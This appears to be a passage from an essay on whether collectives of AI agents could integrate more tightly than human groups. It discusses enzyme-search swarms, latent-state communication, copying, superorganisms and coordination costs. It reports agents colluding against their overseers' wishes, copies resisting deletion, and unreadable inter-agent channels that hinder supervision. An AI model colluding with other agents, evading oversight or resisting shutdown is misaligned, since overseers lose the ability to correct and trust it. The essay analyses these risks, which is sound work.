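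Such a search needs very little coordination, because each agent can examine its share of the enzymes independently. Radner's formula for picking the best of many proposals gives a rough estimate of the time required. If examining one enzyme takes one unit of time, 950 agents need about 211 units to examine 200,000 enzymes and about 10 more to compare their best candidates, so combining the results takes less than 5 per cent of the total. A single agent could have done the same work one enzyme at a time, so the main advantage of using 950 was speed.

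There may also have been fewer than 950 agents running at once. The company's technical report listed 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). If every session had lasted the whole time, each would have averaged fewer than three tokens a second, which is very slow for a language model. So many sessions were probably short, or spent much of their time waiting for other programs.

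How far people guided the search is in dispute. Anthropic wrote that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", whose involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the scientists also chose reverse transcriptases as a test case, according to the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. The report also divides the work into two phases, as Bot Mutiny points out. The search ran without human intervention, but in the later analysis the scientists gave directions while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the system as found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

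Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and shared unpublished work with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the published reports that settles the question.

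Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to the summary in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), MIT Technology Review argued that the agents had done useful grunt work by flagging a pattern around a known enzyme. This dispute matters much less for group size than for the history of biology, because even if Anthropic is right on every point, the search shows only that hundreds of agents can divide up a job whose parts are nearly independent. Writing a browser is a harder test of integration, because one agent's change can break another's work.

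### A network of 626 agents

Agents that belong to different people can also connect with each other. Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, studied 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a network through which agents exchange encrypted messages. Two agents have to accept a "trust link" before they can communicate. Calin, who also wrote the protocol, recorded all the links on 11 February 2026 but couldn't read any messages.

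The agents had an average of 6.3 trust links each, and the best-connected had 39. Two agents linked to the same third agent were linked to each other about 47 times as often as in a random network of the same size and density. Calin compared these patterns with human social networks and placed the average agent in Dunbar's innermost circle of three to five close contacts.

The comparison is weak. The average of 6.3 is above the range of three to five, and it includes 401 links that agents made to themselves, each apparently counted twice. Without these, the average is 5.0. More importantly, a trust link is only a permission to send messages. People have few close friends partly because friendship takes time, whereas an agent can keep a link indefinitely without using it. The average is therefore not evidence of a limit on how many relationships an agent can manage.

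Calin reported that the agents had found and joined the network on their own and that nobody had told them whom to trust. The data can't confirm this, because agents that people had set up by hand look the same in it as those that joined on their own. Agents that had registered one after another were often linked, which Calin compared to friendships between neighbours. But these links could also have come from one person running a script that started several agents at once and linked them all. In a batch of four, each agent would have three links, the most common number in the network, and its contacts would all be linked to each other. Calin himself suggested that automated scripts might explain the links that agents had made to themselves.

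The network was also poorly connected. About a third of the agents were not connected to the main group, even through other agents, and 66 had no links to any other agent. Calin thought this was because the network was young. The agents also had no common task, so even a fully connected network would have shown only that they could exchange messages, not whether they could act together.

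## Arguments for and against tighter integration among AIs

According to Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on a single problem. A group of that size may still be loosely integrated, since its members might hardly interact. The main argument that AI collectives could become more integrated than any human society has two premises:

1. People exchange and take in information slowly, and this limits how tightly a large human group can integrate.
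2. AI systems can exchange and take in information much faster.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else would stop AI systems at about the same point. This third premise often goes unstated, and most objections concern it.

### Slow communication among people

Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) found that speakers of 17 languages convey information at nearly the same rate, about 39 bits a second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that this rate is the information in a syllable multiplied by the number of syllables per second. In some languages, guessing the next syllable is like choosing among 32 possibilities, or 5 bits. In others it is like choosing among 256, or 8 bits. To reach 39 bits a second, speakers need almost eight syllables a second in the first case and about five in the second.

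A 750-word report takes about five minutes to read aloud at a normal pace. If everyone in a group of 150 gave one, the meeting would last twelve and a half hours. With 10,000 people, it would last almost five weeks without a break.

Earlier evidence supports part of the first premise. In simulations by Perret and colleagues, large groups could agree quickly without leaders once each speaker could reach many listeners at once. But many human groups had trouble staying together for reasons largely unrelated to bandwidth, such as quarrels over sharing meat in !Kung camps. Faster communication might have done little to settle those conflicts.

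The telephone and the internet don't test the premise well, because they made messages much faster to send but people still listen and read at about the same speed as before. A fair test would need people who could take in information thousands of times faster, which makes AI systems an interesting case.

### Faster links and the exchange of internal states

An ordinary office network cable carries a billion bits a second. The 750-word report takes up about 36,000 bits as plain text, so the cable can transmit it in 36 microseconds, about eight million times as fast as a speaker. The bottleneck is the time an agent takes to write the report. At 100 tokens a second, it needs ten seconds for the 1,000 or so tokens, which makes it only 30 times as fast as the speaker.

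Some researchers have removed this bottleneck by letting agents exchange internal states instead of words. For each token it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. It also stores some intermediate results in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to process the same text again. If one agent sends its cache to another, the second can continue from there without reading the text the first has already processed.

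An AI's internal states could carry far more information than words. Yingzhuo Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, calculates that one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. But some of that capacity may hold nothing useful, just as a photograph of a blank wall can take up millions of bits. Several tokens together can also convey much of what a single token leaves out.

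Experiments show smaller gains than these numbers suggest. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a problem in turn, and only the solver writes text. Its accuracy was up to 14.6 per cent higher than that of single agents and of teams that communicated in text. It also produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast.

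On one set of easy science questions, accuracy rose from 96.4 to 98.6 per cent with a small model and fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent with a larger one. Each agent also saw the whole question, so the team didn't have to combine separate pieces of information.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) reports a more relevant test, in which several specialist agents each held a different part of the evidence. The agents answered 15 of 65 questions exactly right when they exchanged text messages and 22 when they exchanged internal states. This difference is statistically weak, though a measure that gave partial credit showed a clearer improvement. In 10 of 21 correct cases, removing a specialist with essential evidence changed the answer, so at least some of the information came through the internal states. Each question required about 279 megabytes of internal states, about 60,000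 times as much data as the 750-word report.

This method works best between copies of the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) tested it only with agents that ran the same model, because the numbers have to mean the same thing to sender and receiver. Yingzhuo Liu lists communication between different kinds of model as an unsolved problem, and points out that people can't read the exchanges.

A narrow channel can even be useful. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, suggests in a footnote to an essay that agents may do better communicating in separate tokens, because the sender of a limited message has to work out what matters. Similarly, a manager may understand a project better from a one-page summary than from every email about it.

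### Copying agents and their memories

Copying may matter more than speed. A surgeon needs years to train a successor, while an operator can quickly copy a trained model and start thousands of identical agents. Each agent can also send its notes to all the others at once.

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a version of Google in which copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies review code, answer customers and negotiate contracts according to a single plan. A central copy learns from what the others have seen, then sends out new, specialised copies. Patel expects almost no misunderstandings between the copies, though he is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

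If each of the 30,000 copies sent the central copy 1,000 tokens a day, it would receive 30 million tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second, it could read them in 50 minutes, which no human executive could do. But 1,000 tokens is about 750 words, which would leave out most of a manager's day. Although the copies start with the same knowledge, each would know something different by the evening, so they would have to communicate to keep sharing the same knowledge.

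Patel also draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because organising work inside a firm can be cheaper than arranging it through the market. Since communication between copies would be very cheap, Patel expects AI firms to grow much larger than today's. But Coase's theory depends on the difference between the two costs, so if agents also made it cheaper to find suppliers and negotiate with other companies, a firm might have less reason to do everything itself.

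Patel's essay is also relevant to the objection that societies, unlike organisms, seldom reproduce. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that corporations can't replicate because they are made of people. But an owner could copy a whole team of AI agents, including its members' skills and division of labour, and use the copy in another industry. Successful ways of organising could then spread by copying and selection, as traits do in organisms.

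A thousand copies of a model that answer a thousand customers separately are nearly identical, but they aren't integrated, because they don't act together. In *Q&A*, an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), the philosopher Christian List says that to count as an agent, a group needs a representation of its environment, goals, and the ability to act on that environment in pursuit of those goals. A crowd of people moving through a square doesn't meet these conditions, and a crowd of copies wouldn't either unless someone organised it.

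### The idea of a superorganism

Copies may also start with the same goals. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explores what this could lead to. The paper is about emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains, but much of its reasoning applies to any mind that an operator can copy. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

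A superorganism of emulations would be more productive because its members would accept deletion. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

Shulman also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Most people would consider this a disaster even for the winner, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as a temporary loss and replace the dead members with new copies. If superorganisms had such advantages, competition could make them common even if most emulations preferred to live as separate individuals.

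The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He said that values tend to match more closely within a brain than within a family, and more closely within a firm than within a nation. He thought Shulman had at most shown that groups with shared values would become somewhat larger, not that one would take over the world. Hanson added that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly, and that contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains at a lower cost. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that its copy would stop running when it could no longer pay for its computing time.

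### The cost of hearing from everyone

Even agents with identical goals have to find out what the others know. Suppose each agent writes a report of 1,000 tokens and reads everyone else's.

| Agents | Tokens each agent reads | Tokens the group reads |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 150 | 149,000 | 22 million |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 100 billion |

At one dollar per million tokens, a single round of reports would cost about $22 for 150 agents and $100,000 for 10,000. Faster links would let a group handle more tokens in a given time and so raise the limit on group size, but the number of tokens needed would still grow with the square of the number of agents.

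The limit is looser if every new agent comes with its own processor, because the amount each agent has to read grows only in proportion to the size of the group. But an agent that can hold a million tokens at a time has room for only about 1,000 reports, with nothing left for its own work. In the tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues, agents sometimes received all the data they needed and still miscalculated.

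A group can read far less if its members rely on summaries instead of reading every report. Suppose 100 coordinators each summarise 100 reports, one agent combines their summaries, and all 10,000 agents read the result. If every report and summary has 1,000 tokens, the group reads about 20 million tokens instead of 100 billion. But the final summary reduces 10 million tokens of reports to 1,000, so most of the detail is lost, and the group now has a hierarchy. Cursor's large teams similarly relied on planners, so higher bandwidth seems to delay the need for intermediaries rather than remove it.

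When agents share internal states, the amount of data transferred also grows faster than the group. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four agents in which each passes on the memory it received together with its own. If every agent adds one unit, the three hand-offs carry 1, 2 and 3 units, or 6 in total. A chain of 150 agents would carry 11,175 units in total, which is also the number of pairs in a group of 150.

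Agents cannot avoid some communication, however clever they are. Suppose two programming agents each know which of a million shared files they have changed, and want to find out whether they have both changed any of the same ones. Computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to the number of files, even if they accept a small chance of error. A million bits take only a thousandth of a second to send over an office network cable, so this hardly matters for two agents, but it matters more when thousands of agents have to keep checking against one another.

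Other questions require much less communication. For example, agents can check whether two long documents are identical by comparing short numerical fingerprints, if they accept a tiny risk of error. The bandwidth a group needs therefore depends on the task as well as the number of members.

### The cost of checking on others

Agents that can't take each other's cooperation for granted have to put more effort into securing it. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, analyses this with promise theory, in which each agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. If a shop promises a delivery that passes through several couriers, the customer needs to know that each courier will do its part. In Burgess's model, the effort needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. With minimal trust, every agent has to make promises to every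 other, which means about 50 million pairs in a group of 10,000.

People often decide to trust each other because checking takes too much effort. Copies of one well-tested model might be able to do the same, which would give them an advantage over a group of strangers. They would still need a way to confirm that another agent was a copy and had the instructions it claimed to have. Brito and Baquero found that when agents exchange internal states, checking only the messages people can read is not enough.

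Burgess expects machine societies to have their own version of Dunbar's number, a size beyond which infighting outweighs cooperation, but writes that nobody yet knows what it is. The human number is disputed, so there is little reason to expect a single figure for machines. The limit would presumably be higher for copies that share an owner than for agents with different owners.

### Distance and steps that have to wait

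No link can carry a signal faster than light. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so sending a message to the other side of the world and getting a reply takes at least a fifth of a second. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second could write 20 while it waited. If future agents think 1,000 times as fast, they could write 20,000 in the same time.

A signal crosses 500 metres of fibre in a data centre in 2.5 microseconds, while a fast nerve impulse takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the foot. Measured by signal delay, agents in one building could be far more closely connected than the parts of a human body, and agents on different continents less so. A worldwide collective would probably make quick decisions locally, as large human organisations do.

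Agents also have to wait when one step depends on another. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of agents on tasks in which each step can start only after certain earlier ones are finished. The tasks imitate real searches for better ways to train AI models, where each new method is a variation on an earlier one. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step takes one unit of time in the first layer, rising steadily to ten in the last.

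These settings imply about 3,000 units of work. But the longest chain runs through all 17 layers and takes about 94 units, and no agent can start a step in that chain until the previous one is finished. So even with unlimited agents and instant communication, a group could finish only a little over 30 times as fast as a single agent. Tasks with shorter chains, such as the search for enzymes by 950 agents, would allow a larger speedup.

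### Copies with different interests

These drawbacks apply even to agents that want the same thing. Bodies are so tightly integrated partly because their cells have very little conflict with one another. West and colleagues found that complex organisms whose cells can't live independently have evolved only where cells stay together after dividing, so that all the cells are clones. In slime moulds, by contrast, separate cells gather to form a body. These cells can be very closely related, but they never became permanently dependent on one another.

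Hamilton's rule explains why clones cooperate. Natural selection favours a sacrifice if:

rB − C > 0

C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. For clones, r is 1, so a cell gains by helping another whenever the benefit is greater than the cost. A sibling with an r of 1/2 gains only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

Copies of an AI model resemble cloned cells, but they don't necessarily share interests. Cloned cells do because the same genes get passed on whichever cell reproduces, whereas an agent's aims come from its instructions as well as its training. If one company tells a copy to buy a building cheaply and another tells a second copy to sell it at a high price, the two agents have opposite aims even though they run the same model. Copies with different owners may therefore conflict more than different models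 that work for the same owner.

Conflict can also appear inside one company. Patel argues that every employee in a firm of copies would pursue only the firm's profits. But many quarrels between departments happen because they are responsible for different goals, not because their staff are selfish. A copy responsible for meeting a launch date could likewise disagree with a copy responsible for safety. Even copies with the same goal may favour different plans if they have seen different evidence, although sharing that evidence should usually help.

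Finally, copies that keep notes or continue to learn will become less alike, and Hanson argued that their values may change as they adapt to local conditions. He thought detecting and correcting such changes could be expensive.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that well-aligned agents don't necessarily form a well-aligned collective. They compare agents to a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, while ten continue and bring home a catch. Next time, more captains may ignore the warning, even though most meant to do the right thing. Better radios wouldn't help, because the captains already know about the whales. Laws and reputations discourage such behaviour among people, but Bariach and Law think agents don't yet have an equivalent.

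How far AIs can integrate may therefore depend on who owns them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Each platform's agents might then be better integrated than any human organisation, while agents as a whole might be less integrated than the citizens of an ordinary country, who share courts.

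Agents might also develop common aims that no owner gave them. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, distinguishes swarms, whose members react to their neighbours, from tribes, which share norms, ideals and lasting institutions. He argues that AI agents have begun to form tribes. His main evidence is a 2026 incident in which agents meant to work separately cooperated. They developed shared rules and ways to recognise each other, and considered using their own resources to benefit the group.

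Models learn from a huge amount of writing about human groups, so the agents may have been imitating a tribe. Even so, the incident suggests that agents don't always need a designer to organise them. But they cooperated against the wishes of the people in charge, so agents that are aligned with each other may not be aligned with their owners. Morris notes that tribal instincts also divide human groups from one another.

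### Selecting and resetting agents

One reply to the objection from interests is that designers can choose the members of an AI collective in a way that no society can choose its citizens. Shulman described how operators might test a saved emulation in many staged situations, inspect its software directly and copy it only if it proved loyal. They could then replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time, before its values changed. This could fill a whole army or bureaucracy with copies that had the same loyalties.

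Human institutions have much weaker tools. An army can train soldiers and expel disloyal ones, but it can't make a million copies of its most reliable soldier or restore him every morning to his state the day before. Each reset of an AI also resembles the way an animal's body starts from a single cell, which removes most of the differences that could lead to conflict.

Resetting an agent to its saved state also erases what it has learned since then. Operators can save the useful lessons and pass them on, but they would have to avoid passing on the unwanted changes too. Very frequent resets therefore suit routine work better than research or negotiation, where experience matters.

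Conflict can persist even when a powerful partner favors those who cooperate. Legume plants give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more, yet West and colleagues still find enough conflict in this partnership for cheats to do well. Designers who select AI agents for cooperation have much more control than a plant does, but their tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. An agent could pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that arises only when thousands of agents interact.

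Human bandwidth also limits supervision. Davenport thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and argues that governments should outlaw large swarms. That number seems too low for simple jobs whose results a program can check, but nobody could follow 10,000 agents individually. Supervisors would have to rely on other agents, whose loyalty they would also need to check. This would be harder because people can't read agents' internal states without special tools.

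Selection works only on agents that the selector controls, so a company can reset its own agents but not a competitor's. Shulman suggested that distrustful states could monitor agreements using joint teams made up of copies from each side. Each member could warn its own side about violations, and regular resets would stop the team from carrying away secrets. This could work in principle, but the states would first have to agree to let the teams in.

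### Errors that copies share

Close similarity also makes a group worse at noticing its own mistakes. List describes a study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller took the most common answer to each question in multiple-choice exams. Together, these answers scored much higher on average than the students did, because the students made different mistakes and wrong answers tended to be outvoted.

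Condorcet's jury theorem shows why a group benefits when its members err independently. Suppose each member answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If all the members are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, however large the group.

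Real copies fall between these extremes, because different instructions and random choices produce some variety. If they all gave the same answer to half the questions and made independent errors on the rest, even a huge group would be right at most 80 per cent of the time. A group whose members follow the majority, as agents did in experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, could do worse, because early mistakes would spread.

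Patel thinks even a very efficient AI firm would need a market, where profits and losses reveal mistakes its planning missed. People who disagree with the majority similarly help human societies notice mistakes, although they also make it harder to act together.

Uniformity may slow invention too. Hanson pointed out that a copy with the best average performance across many tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist. But once copies have adapted to different tasks, it may be hard to merge them into one mind that has everything they learned. Patel's comparison with the body offers a partial answer, since nearly every cell carries the same DNA but uses only some of it. Agents can likewise run the same model with different instructions and notes, though they all share any weakness in the model.

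Operators can further reduce shared errors by using models from several developers. Such a group would be more likely to notice a mistake, but its members would usually have to communicate in words and could rely less on having similar habits and aims. The group would therefore lose some of the advantages that make tighter integration among copies plausible.
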